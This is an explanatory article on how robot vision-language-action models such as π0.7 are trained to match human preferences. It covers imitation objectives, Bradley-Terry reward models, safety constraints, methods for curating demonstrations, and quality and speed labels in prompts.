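# Aligning robot foundation models with human preferences, from training data to deployment

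## What robot foundation models are and what it means to match human preferences

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movement. Developers train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, then adapt it to a new robot or task. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images, text and readings from the robot's own joints and outputs a series of actions. A VLA is one kind of policy, the term roboticists use for any function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, an essay for general readers, lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs, and leaves open whether VLAs will remain the main approach.

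Robot foundation models learn mostly by copying people. Someone operates a robot remotely while it records what it sees and how it moves, and the network is trained to reproduce the recorded actions. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the method is called imitation learning or behaviour cloning. Robots trained this way can fold shirts and make espresso, but they can also finish a job in a way nobody wanted. Matching a model to human preferences means getting the robot to do what people asked, in a manner they would choose, while staying within limits that hold regardless of anyone's preferences.

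### From camera images to movement

*A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a VLA into a vision encoder, a language-model backbone and an action decoder. For example, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA of that name from the American company Physical Intelligence, with about five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

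At the start of each cycle, π0.7 takes images from up to four cameras, one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. It also takes up to six past frames from each camera, spaced a second apart. The vision encoder cuts every image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. The model also receives the robot's joint positions and a text prompt with the overall task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and a few labels for how to do it, such as speed and quality.

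All of this passes through the backbone, Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google. It was trained on images and text before it was trained on any robot data, which is why a VLA can connect the word "peeler" to an object on a table.

A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes the backbone's internal activations as input and produces the movement. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds towards a plausible sequence of motor commands. Because the starting numbers differ each time, the same scene can lead to different motions. This is useful because if half the demonstrations pass a cup to the left of a vase and half to the right, a network that produced the average motion would drive the cup into the vase.

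The model outputs an action chunk, which is 50 future steps predicted at once. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 Hz, or 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. On the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm that runs at 20 Hz, a chunk covers two and a half seconds.

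Models output commands in chunks because large networks are slow. Yu and colleagues list RT-2, an early Google VLA with 55 billion parameters, at one to three commands a second, and the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA at six. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, needs 73 milliseconds per calculation, which allows fewer than 14 calculations a second, but it can still control a robot at 50 Hz because each calculation yields many commands. However, a robot that executes 25 commands at 50 Hz moves for half a second using images it took before the chunk began, which is probably long enough to close a gripper too hard.

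As of late 2026, the strongest VLAs come from a handful of companies, and most are available only to partners or through a waiting list. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest system, released on 10 November, as its most capable VLA. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid running the model picked metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays on live production lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success. Across more than 200 laboratory tasks, the model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of Google's earlier versions, depending on the task, but these figures do not compare it with rival models. The two start-ups usually mentioned alongside Google DeepMind are Physical Intelligence and Generalist, whose GEN-1.5 learned new tasks from a few examples. Understanding Robots' *Why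 the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that both opened waiting lists for their best models on 13 October. Outside developers also widely use π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model with downloadable weights.

A 96% success rate measures how often the brackets reached their trays, but not whether the robot scratched them on the way or whether the people on the line found its movements alarming.

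### Why copying is only a stand-in

The training objective for imitation learning fits on one line:

maximise the average, over the dataset, of log π(a | o, c)

Here o is the recent observations (images and joint positions), c is the prompt, a is the action chunk the person performed next, and π(a | o, c) is the probability the policy assigns to that chunk. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether the run went well or what the person being served thought of it.

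In *Towards Safe and Aligned Embodied AI*, a set of talk slides from Berkeley, Tian calls imitation a "proxy" for the true objective. Tian gives the example of a robot that hands over a bag of chips as instructed but crushes them by gripping the middle of the bag. In Tian's tests on real robots, policies trained by imitation crushed the chips, contaminated the water when they picked up a cup, and dropped a fork they should have put down gently.

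The bag handover shows where the objective goes wrong. Operators often cannot feel through a remote rig how hard the gripper presses, so suppose they squeeze the middle of the bag in 70 of 100 demonstrations and hold it by the edges in the other 30. On the choice of grip alone, a policy that copies this 70/30 mixture gets an average log-probability of about −0.61, while a policy that holds the edges 90% of the time gets about −1.64. The gentler policy scores much worse because it assigns a low probability to what most operators did. More training on those recordings won't fix this, because the objective treats every recorded chunk as an equally good answer.

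Adding recordings does not necessarily help either. Ai and colleagues trained laundry-folding models on progressively larger and lower-quality subsets of the same data. The models trained without labels for the quality of each demonstration could get worse as the dataset grew.

Recording better demonstrations helps a lot with a single well-defined task, but it has two limits as a general solution. First, robot data is expensive (Yu and colleagues put π0's training set at more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings), and discarding every imperfect recording wastes useful data. Second, people disagree about which demonstrations are better. A warehouse may want a fast grip and a parent at home a careful one, and a dataset containing only one of them cannot meet both preferences.

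### The right task, the right manner, and limits

A robot can fail to do what someone wanted in different ways. It may do the wrong task and bring a can of nuts. It may do the right task in the wrong manner and crush the bag. Or it may cross a limit, for example by closing the gripper on the person's fingers during the handover. Each failure needs its own remedy, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others.

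Doing the right task depends partly on following language instructions, and training a robot to copy recordings can undermine this. If the recordings always show the same behaviour in a given scene, the trained model will often ignore the instruction and repeat that behaviour. Ai and colleagues tested this with a table-clearing task. Their data had always shown rubbish going into the rubbish bin and dishes into a tub, so they asked for the reverse to see whether the robot would follow the instruction or repeat what it had learned. Earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better.

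Manner is harder to specify because people leave most of it unstated. Someone who asks for chips, for example, does not add that they want them whole. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that conventional task-completion metrics overlook how people perceive and interact with a robot, and that a single unexpected movement can be a fault of the body, the policy and social judgement at once. Manner also varies between people and occasions, so it is where we can most naturally speak of preferences in the strict sense, meaning judgements that one way of doing a task is better than another.

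Limits differ from preferences in that nobody should be able to trade them away. A person in a hurry may reasonably accept a few broken chips, but a maximum force on a human hand should hold regardless. Grip force is a matter of preference when the gripper holds a bag, but it needs a limit when the gripper holds a finger, because too much force can cause injury. Engineers therefore have to know what the gripper is touching before they know which kind of rule applies.

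### Comparisons, rewards, values and advantages

To train on preferences, a developer has to turn them into numbers. Developers usually start with comparison data, which consists of pairs of runs (a run is one complete attempt at a task) and a record of which run in each pair a person preferred. People find it easier to say which of two handovers was better than to score each out of ten, and different raters may use the same scale differently.

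A reward is a number that says how good a run, or a moment within it, was. To get from comparisons to rewards, most methods rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, r_A and r_B are the rewards of runs A and B, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that people prefer A. That chance rises to about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, estimating rewards from people's choices. If raters choose the edge grip over the squeeze in 88 comparisons out of 100, the rewards that make those answers most probable differ by about 2.

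The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Comparisons alone therefore cannot tell a robot whether a run was good enough or whether both options were unacceptable. A comparison between two runs that both crushed the bag still produces a winner. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may not fit this prediction, especially when one pair makes them think about speed and the next about care. A 50–50 split also looks the same whether all the raters are indifferent or half strongly disagree with the other half.

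A reward often arrives late. Suppose the robot earns 1 if the bag arrives whole and 0 if it does not. The deciding moment was the grip, several seconds earlier. A value function deals with this by predicting, from any moment in a run, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of an action is then how much better things turned out than the value function expected:

advantage = reward received during the action + value afterwards − value before

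Suppose a bag survives 20% of squeezes and 90% of edge grips. For the policy that squeezes 70% of the time, the value just before the gripper closes is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Choosing the edge grip raises the value to 0.9, an advantage of +0.49, while choosing the squeeze lowers it to 0.2, an advantage of −0.21. Training that makes high-advantage actions more probable will shift the policy towards the edge grip, which plain copying of the same runs could not do. Advantages are relative to the current policy, so once the robot always uses the edge grip, the value before the grip is 0.9 and the edge grip has an advantage of zero.

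Tian's slides combine these pieces into one objective borrowed from control engineering. The robot should maximise the expected sum of task rewards over the next stretch of time plus the value of the state it ends in, while keeping the probability of staying within a set of safe states at or above a threshold Δ. The reward can represent both the task and the manner of doing it, and the safety limit is a separate condition.

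An example shows why it helps to keep safety conditions separate from the reward. Suppose a fast handover earns a reward of 1 and a slow one 0.8, and the robot loses 100 whenever its gripper pinches a finger. If the fast version pinches once in 1,000 handovers and the slow one never does, the fast version averages 0.9, so a robot that maximised this reward would choose it and keep pinching fingers. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the choice, but the developer would have to guess a large enough penalty. With a condition, the developer states the tolerable probability of a pinch directly. Getting a neural network to meet that condition is much harder than stating it.

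### Why the chatbot recipe transfers poorly

Chatbot developers faced a similar gap between imitating people and satisfying them, and they largely closed it by having people compare the model's answers. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to imitate text, sample several answers to the same prompt, and ask people to rank them. They then fit a reward model to the rankings and train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Tian's slides describe the same steps for robots and note that the method has not yet had the same impact there.

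Time is the most obvious obstacle. A chatbot can produce thousands of answers in the time a robot needs to hand over one bag. Some of the kitchen tasks Ai and colleagues tested take up to five minutes. At five minutes per run, 1,000 pairs of runs would take a robot about 167 hours, not counting the time someone spends putting objects back between runs. A simulator could help, but Tian notes that an accurate one is usually unavailable for the place where the robot will work.

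Learning from feedback can also cause damage, because the model has to try things, including bad things. A poor draft from a chatbot annoys a rater for half a minute, while a poor attempt by a robot arm can break a cup, the arm itself or someone's wrist. Even a good policy can be unsafe if its commands arrive late. Understanding Robots warns that a half-second delay could lead to a serious safety incident.

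Human judgements are also scarce, and each one provides less information. The reward model has to work from video, and according to Tian's slides, learning a high-quality reward from images by ordinary methods takes an impractical amount of human feedback. The real-robot experiments in the slides used only 20 human rankings. Developers can collect more judgements by sending videos to raters anywhere, but a video of a sealed bag of chips does not show whether the chips are broken.

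The judgements may not transfer between robots, either. When Ai and colleagues moved shirt folding from a light two-armed robot to the heavier UR5e, the model switched from a tilted grasp to a vertical one that suited the larger arm. A rater who had learned to prefer the tilted grasp on the small robot would have marked down the better grasp for the UR5e.

The last difficulty is that many preference methods need the probability of a model's output, which some robot models cannot readily calculate. These methods raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, also generate actions as tokens and can use these methods with little change. Models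 that generate movement by flow matching do not provide this probability directly. Ai and colleagues note that their action expert optimises an approximate lower bound on the log-probability and has no exact formula for it. A developer who wants π0.7 to squeeze less often therefore cannot simply look up the probability of a squeeze and lower it.

Learning from experience on real robots is still possible. Physical Intelligence had already used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for espresso making, box building and laundry, where it is fairly easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to affordably collect enough human judgements of the way a robot carries out a task.

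### Where in a model's life preferences can enter

Yu and colleagues split training into pre-training, which gives a vision-language model an initial ability to act, and post-training, which adapts that generalist to particular tasks and settings. Preferences can enter at both stages, and again once the robot is at work. Before pre-training, developers choose which demonstrations the model will copy, and they can label the mediocre ones so that it learns from them without reproducing them by default. During post-training, they collect comparisons and fit a reward to them, or adjust the policy directly on preferred and rejected runs. They also train on people's corrections and the results of real attempts. Safety limits must still hold after all of this adjustment and while the robot is in use. Once the robot is running, its user can steer it without retraining, and a failure detector can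 stop it or call a person to take over. Testing starts before release and continues afterwards, because many buyers will fine-tune the model again on their own robots and data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an arrangement in which customers upload the recordings that determine details such as how the robot grips a bag, and the company trains and hosts the adapted model.

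## Selecting the demonstrations to train on

A developer has to choose which recordings a robot will copy before anyone can compare the robot's runs or fit a reward to them. That choice already reflects preferences, because the policy will take on the recorded operators' speed, habits and mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 bag handovers, 70 used a squeeze and 30 used an edge grip. If the developer deletes 50 of the squeezes, the policy will learn to hold the bag by its edges about 60% of the time, with no change to the training method.

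A trained policy can also use the most common strategy in its data more often than the demonstrators did. For *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations of a robot arm tucking a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of them the operator slid the bin into place, and in the rest the operator picked it up and set it down. The trained robot always slid it. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable, the robot failed every time, although picking up the bin still worked and a third of the demonstrations had used that method.

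Collecting more demonstrations does not make up for selecting them poorly. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA's developers heavily reduced the weight of DROID because it hurt performance, even though DROID is one of the largest robot datasets, with 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions.

### Screening by hand

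The simplest method is to watch the recordings and throw out the bad ones. For *Imagining Recovery* (2026), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations each of picking, placing and pushing, discarded every run that failed a quality check and left out idle motion. The training data therefore contained no collisions or displaced objects, and the researchers had to add the ability to recover from them after training, while the robot was running.

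*Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes the winning entry in a robotics competition. The team shortened pauses and replanned repeated approaches in its demonstrations, then added recovery demonstrations that began from failures, such as a grasp on the wrong part of a bottle. They left the actions that led to each failure out of the training data, because the policy would otherwise have learned to make the mistake as well as fix it. They also used quotas to keep ordinary demonstrations in every training batch. Physical Intelligence describes a similar process among its customers, who test a model on their robot and use its failures to choose what to record next.

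How much a demonstration helps depends a good deal on whether it suits the model that will learn from it, so keeping every run that completed the task can be a poor rule. *DATAFARM* (2026) tested that rule on π0.5, the open-weight VLA, using successful runs from a motion planner, software that computes movements from a model of the scene. Fine-tuning on these runs raised the VLA's success rate from 1.7% to only 8.3%, while human demonstrations raised it to 61.7%. Planner runs generated to fit what the model had already learned raised it to 56.7%.

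Selecting demonstrations by expert ratings can also fail to help. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, fine-tuned a VLA on 720 demonstrations of six real tasks and got 60.0% success. Training on only the two-thirds that ranked highest on expert-defined quality gave 47.3%, no better than the 50.0% from a random two-thirds. But all 720 demonstrations were good, so there was little difference in quality to rate.

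### Scores computed from the recordings alone

Inexperienced operators tend to move jerkily, so smoothness is an easy way to estimate skill. In *Learning from the Best* (2026), a policy trained on the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations of the simulated Transport task had a 16% higher success rate. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from ranking demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, but acknowledges that this does not capture every aspect of quality.

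Scores used to select demonstrations can miss whether the robot made the right movement. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) spoiled 40% of a set of simulated pick-and-place demonstrations and tested whether seven scores could find them. When the spoiled demonstrations contained shaking, detours or early cut-offs, filtering with an outlier detector raised the policy's success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% achieved with perfect filtering. Bedi then made the spoiled demonstrations drop the object halfway. Smoothness rated these above the clean ones, and filtering by it lowered success from 36.0% to 27.3%. The best score, which compared the arm's path with those of the nearest other demonstrations, recovered about a third of the lost performance. The simulator was simple and each result rests on three repeats, so the exact figures may not hold. The mechanism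 is still plausible, because dropping an object may well take a smoother movement than setting it down carefully.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues look at actions together with the situations that prompted them. Their method, DemInf, scores demonstrations by mutual information, the amount that the robot's observations S reveal about the operator's actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a cup stands equally often in one of four places, and each place requires a different reach. An operator who always uses the matching reach has H(A) = 2 and H(A | S) = 0, for a score of 2 bits. An operator who picks at random between two reaches at each place, but uses all four equally often overall, scores 1 bit. An operator who never moves is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because H(A) is also 0.

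Camera images are too complex for this calculation, so DemInf trains two small networks that compress observations and action chunks into short lists of numbers. For each recorded moment, it finds the most similar moments in observation and action combined. It then counts how many moments are at least that close in observation alone, and how many in action alone. The fewer there are, the more closely the observation and action are related, and the higher the moment's score. DemInf averages the scores over each run and discards the lowest-scoring runs. It discards whole runs because the instant when a gripper closes is hard to predict, so filtering single moments would remove the grasps.

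On RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with operators of varying skill, filtering beat training on all 300 demonstrations by over 10% on the Can task. On the Square task, DemInf was the only method that beat training on the full dataset. The researchers also tested a real arm, using data in which the operator had deliberately botched half the runs. Removing half the demonstrations helped the robot load a dish rack but made it slightly worse at putting a pen in a cup. The researchers suspect that the robot needed the extra images to learn the harder pen task, even when the actions in them were poor.

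A long pause can raise a run's DemInf score, because a robot that stands still is very predictable. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues therefore recommend removing pauses before scoring. But this could also remove pauses that matter to how a task is done, such as waiting until a person has hold of the bag.

### Estimating each demonstration's effect

CUPID estimates what each demonstration does to the policy's results. It relies on influence functions, a technique for predicting how a model would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. The developer trains a policy on all the data, lets it attempt the task several times, and marks each run as a success (R = +1) or a failure (R = −1). Then:

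score of a demonstration = average over the runs of R × (its influence on the actions in that run)

The influence of a recorded step (s, a) on an action a′ that the robot took in situation s′ is

−∇ log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, ℓ is the training error on the recorded step, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. A positive value means extra weight on the recorded step would have made the robot's action more likely. CUPID adds up the values for every pair of steps and divides by the run's length. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely or those in failed runs less likely.

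The method needs a trained policy, its training data and some judged runs of that policy. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs per task on a real arm and 100 in simulation. The method takes about as much compute as training the policy.

The table below ranks a few demonstrations, using invented numbers. A handover robot delivers the bag in all four runs but crushes it in runs 3 and 4. The middle columns give each demonstration's influence on each run.

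| Demonstration | Run 1, whole | Run 2, whole | Run 3, crushed | Run 4, crushed | Score if the bag must be whole | Score if any delivery counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick edge grip | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| B: slow edge grip | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| C: catches a slipping bag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D: quick squeeze | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.35 |

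The squeeze demonstration ranks first if any delivery counts as success, but if the bag must arrive whole, it ranks last and the developer drops it. The recovery demonstration scores zero under both definitions of success because no bag slipped in these four runs, so a developer who keeps only the top two demonstrations will drop it.

In the recycling-bin task, CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and shifted the data towards picking the bin up, raising success from zero to between 84% and 88%. Curation does not always help this much. On the simulated Square task, removing almost any data made the policy worse, while the much easier Lift task needed only about 15% of the data.

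*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects demonstrations without needing judged runs. It builds a datamodel, which predicts how well a policy would do if trained on a given subset of the data. In the basic version, the developer trains many policies on random subsets and fits a score to each demonstration. If policies trained with a certain demonstration do three points better on average than those trained without it, its score is about three. For large policies, another version saves compute by calculating the scores from gradients taken through a training run. Both versions can measure performance by how well the policy predicts a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. Across 50 simulated tasks, keeping the top 10% of the older data beat the best rival method by 10%. DataMIL also found useful recordings for a Tiago robot, although none of the data came from that robot.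 The method takes several times as much compute as training on all the data.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, also use held-out demonstrations, and score each recorded step by its most relevant match among them. Like DemInf, their method selects whole runs. When they selected single steps, they got too many grasps and lost reaching motions and alternative strategies.

Newer work has made influence estimates practical for VLAs. ATHENA cut the compute for 50 simulated tasks from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) uses a single trial pass through the data to compare how each recorded step would change the model with how clean demonstrations of a similar moment would change it.

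| Method | Test | Data removed | Success with all data | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID (Agia and colleagues) | Real bookshelf task, 25 runs | Half | 44% | 84% |
| ATHENA (Xu and colleagues) | 50 simulated tasks | Half | 29.4% | 30.3% |
| ATHENA (Xu and colleagues) | Six real tasks, 150 runs | A third | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| RoboDrop (Xu and colleagues) | Four real tasks, 80 runs | A fifth | 35.0% | 63.75% |

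RoboDrop's gain is the largest on several tasks at once, but the test favored it because the method removed a fifth of the recordings, the same share that came from less skilled operators. When the method chose its own cut-off, success reached 67.5%. ATHENA started from good recordings, and its gain on real robots was 12 more successes in 150 attempts.

*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results less favorable to selection methods. It compared ways of choosing 450 of 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks to supplement a handful for each new task. With a small policy called Octo, random choice gave 30.9% success, the method of Lee and colleagues 29.8%, DataMIL 30.8%, RoboDrop 33.4%, and the paper's own method, PICKER, 35.3%. PICKER selects demonstrations on which the unmodified policy makes the same errors as on the new task, and it needs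 about 2 minutes of computing per task, compared with 505 for DataMIL. The comparison may favor PICKER, since Jeong and colleagues had an interest in its success and had to adapt the other methods' code. Even so, the narrow margins over random choice suggest that selection helps mainly when the data contains plainly bad recordings.

### Weighting whole datasets

Pre-training draws on dozens of datasets, and scoring every run in them takes a lot of resources. Developers can instead choose how often to sample from each dataset during training. For early generalist models, they did this by intuition. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) reports that the RT-X models used 12 of more than 60 available datasets, with weights that experts chose.

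Re-Mix sets the weights automatically. It trains a reference policy, then a second policy on a mixture that keeps shifting towards the datasets where the second policy lags furthest behind the reference. It compares the two policies because a high error may only mean that a dataset is noisy. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two datasets. On dataset A, both policies have an error of 0.90, the lowest that its noise allows. On dataset B, the reference has reached 0.50 and the second policy 0.60. Weighting by the gap favours B, whereas weighting by error alone would favour A, where neither policy can improve.

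Dataset weights chosen by Re-Mix outperform uniform weights by 38% and human-chosen ones by 32%, but finding them required training two full-size policies. ProMix searches for weights with a 15-million-parameter model, which takes 11 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a full-scale search with a seven-billion-parameter policy. Its weights raised average success from 68.4% to 76.2%, and success on the worst dataset from 51.4% to 68.5%.

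Some developers still use simple rules. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes sampling most groups of robots in proportion to the square root of how much data each group has. If one robot has 10,000 recordings and another has 100, the smaller set gets about 9% of the samples. It would get 1% if sampling were proportional to size and 50% if both sets were sampled equally. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that reweighting cannot supply behaviour that nobody recorded.

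### What filtering throws away

Nearly all of these filters could penalize careful but slow runs. In the RoboDrop tests, Xu and colleagues checked how well each score separated skilled operators from less skilled ones on RoboMimic. Given one run of each kind, RoboDrop ranked the skilled one higher 88% of the time, compared with 84% for sorting by duration alone. Benchmark quality labels therefore largely reflect speed, and a filter that matches them well will probably mark down an operator who slows to protect a glass.

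Selection can discard rare recoveries for a different reason. A judged run may never reach the situation they address, as with the slipping bag, and they score poorly on any measure that rewards similarity to the other demonstrations. Developers can protect them with quotas, or replace them with corrections that people make during later runs.

Minority styles fare worst when they are also less regular. In the recycling-bin test, DemInf rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality because their motions varied more, and policies trained on its selection went back to sliding. CUPID favoured pick-and-place only because the researchers evaluated the robot with the altered bin. With the original bin, sliding would presumably have succeeded, and CUPID would have had little basis for favouring pick-and-place.

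Repeated filtering could make this worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on text from earlier models, filtering that text by its probability under a reference model removed nearly every rare word within twelve generations. Favouring rare words kept more of them, but also kept the errors around them. The parallel with robots applies only where developers feed a policy's own successful runs back into its training. Developers could also select for variety from the start, though *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) predicts that selecting by quality scores will work better when good and bad recordings are mixed.

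The scores are also specific to one task. Dass and colleagues found that the recordings with the highest and lowest scores often looked alike, because similar scenes can call for very different actions. A single ranking across many tasks tends to favour tasks with stronger training signals, so ATHENA combines a recording's rank for its own task with its rank for all the others. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), the best choice of score for each phase of a task did not carry over to other tasks.

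### Selecting by manner, and at full scale

These studies choose data to raise success rates. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues remark that the filtered policies also moved better, but they did not measure this. The same methods could select for how the robot moves without new mathematics. In CUPID, a person could mark R for gentleness instead of success, as the whole-bag column in the table does. For DataMIL and RoboDrop, the developer could hold out gentle demonstrations. Twenty-five judged runs per task is close to the 20 human rankings in Tian's experiments, so the labour looks manageable. However, nobody has shown that so few judgements can reliably pick out gentle recordings, and gentleness may differ between runs by far less than success and failure do.

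Filtering also selects the same demonstrations for every user, so it cannot suit both a warehouse and a parent at home. Keeping the recordings and labelling how the task was done in each one avoids this.

Selection is less developed for the largest training mixtures. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) describes a mixture of about 2.4 million runs from which the developers removed only broken, incomplete or very short recordings. They didn't weight the sources, so the biggest ones counted most. The main obstacle is probably deciding which runs to judge, because a model meant for thousands of tasks has no single target. Computing is probably a smaller problem. ATHENA used 25.7 GPU-hours for 9.34 hours of recordings. If computing time grew in proportion to the data, scoring the 10,000 hours behind π0 would take about 27,500 GPU-hours, which a large company can afford.

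Small stand-in models might help select demonstrations for larger ones. Data that CUPID chose using small single-task policies also improved a fine-tuned π0, and ProMix's weights carried over to a model more than 400 times larger. However, π0.5 learned almost nothing from the planner runs in *DATAFARM*, even though they were good solutions to their tasks, so a recording that helps one model may be of little use to another.

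## Labelling mixed-quality data with how each task was done

A developer can keep slow, clumsy or failed recordings instead of deleting them, and label each one with how it went. The policy then learns what hurried work and careful work look like, and at run time the user asks for the kind they want. Researchers call this conditioning, because the policy's actions depend on the label as well as on the images. Physical Intelligence relied on it heavily for π0.7, which it introduced in April 2026. The training data included failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and runs from the company's tests of earlier models.

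### Why unlabelled styles interfere

Suppose two operators record equal numbers of bag handovers and never drop a bag. One holds the bag weakly by its edges and carries it slowly. The other squeezes the middle and swings the bag across quickly. A policy trained on the pooled recordings picks one of the two grips at random, then computes a new action chunk about every half second during the carry. If the bag hides the fingers from the cameras, the policy's input doesn't show which grip it took, so each new chunk is as likely to be fast as slow. Over a carry of four chunks, a robot holding the edges has a 1 in 16 chance of staying slow throughout. About 47% of all runs will therefore combine the weak grip with a fast swing, which neither operator ever did.

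Showing the policy earlier camera frames helps, since it may have seen its own fingers close, but a label settles the matter for the whole run. In symbols, an unlabelled policy learns

π(a | o) = Σ_m P(m | o) π(a | o, m)

where m is the style of the recording. Each time it computes a chunk, it in effect draws a style according to how common that style was in similar scenes. Putting m in the prompt lets the user choose the style.

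Labels also remove the penalty that copying puts on good behaviour. In the earlier example of 70 squeezes and 30 edge grips, the policy that reproduced the mixture had an average log-probability of −0.61, and the gentler policy scored much worse. If raters give every squeeze a quality of 2 and every edge grip a 5, a policy can use the number in the prompt to predict nearly every recorded grip correctly. It squeezes for a 2 and holds the edges for a 5, so its average log-probability is close to 0. The best-scoring policy can now also be gentle when the prompt contains a 5.

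### The prompt of π0.7

Ai and colleagues attach the following information to the overall task instruction. They call the first three items episode metadata.

| Part of the prompt | Content during training | How often training leaves it out | Setting at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the run in timesteps, in bins of 500 | 5% of the time, plus the 15% when all metadata is missing | The 15th percentile of run lengths for the task |
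| Quality | Score from 1 to 5 given by a person | As for speed | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether a person marked a mistake in this part of the run | As for speed | False |
| Subtask text | The current step, such as "pick up the peeler" | 30% of the time when subgoal images are present | Written by a second model or a person |
| Subgoal images | Pictures of the scene a few seconds later | 75% of the time | Optional, generated by an image model |
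| Control mode | Whether commands refer to the joints or the gripper's position | Never | Chosen for the task |

The speed label measures a run's duration in time steps. On a robot that runs at 50 Hz, 500 steps take 10 seconds, so the example prompt for peeling vegetables, "Speed: 8000", sets a target of about 160 seconds. Only 15% of the recorded runs are faster than the 15th-percentile duration, so with that target the robot tries to work quickly but stays within the range of its data. Mistake labels apply to parts of a run. If an operator fumbles a grasp and then recovers, only the fumble needs the label, and the model can still learn the recovery as good work.

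Subgoal images supply details that are hard to put into words, such as how the gripper should grasp a fridge handle. A separate 14-billion-parameter model, adapted from an image generator called BAGEL, draws the scene as it should look at the end of the current step. This takes about 1.25 seconds on four GPUs, and the robot keeps moving while it waits. Ai and colleagues include these images in only a quarter of training examples because the robot's model learns much faster with them, since it only has to work out the movement between the current view and the subgoal.

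Leaving parts out at random has two purposes. The user can omit anything they have no view about, and the model learns to predict actions both with and without the labels. Ai and colleagues exploit the second ability to strengthen the labels' effect on difficult tasks, through a method called classifier-free guidance:

guided prediction = prediction with labels + β × (prediction with labels − prediction without)

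Ai and colleagues set β to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2 and apply the formula in every round of flow matching. As a simplified example, if the labels alone would raise the hand's speed from 10 to 12 centimetres a second, a β of 1.7 would raise it to 15.4. They presumably kept β moderate because guidance can push a motion beyond what the labels normally produce.

### Performance with and without labels

The most direct test of the labels was the laundry-folding experiment described earlier, in which models without labels could get worse as the dataset grew. Ai and colleagues trained models on the top 30% of the demonstrations by quality and speed, then on the top 50%, the top 80% and all of them. The models with labels kept improving, even when the worst 20% of demonstrations were added.

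In another test, removing either the metadata or all the runs recorded during earlier evaluations lowered performance on laundry, espresso making and box building, mainly in successes per hour. Metadata seems to matter most when the data contains both very good and very bad runs, as evaluation data does.

The full π0.7 matched Physical Intelligence's earlier reinforcement-learning specialists on each of these tasks. On box building and the hardest laundry items, it had more successes per hour than they did. However, its data included runs recorded during the specialists' training, so it partly learned the tasks from them. The result shows that one general model can learn the skills of several specialists, but not that it could have reached the same level without them.

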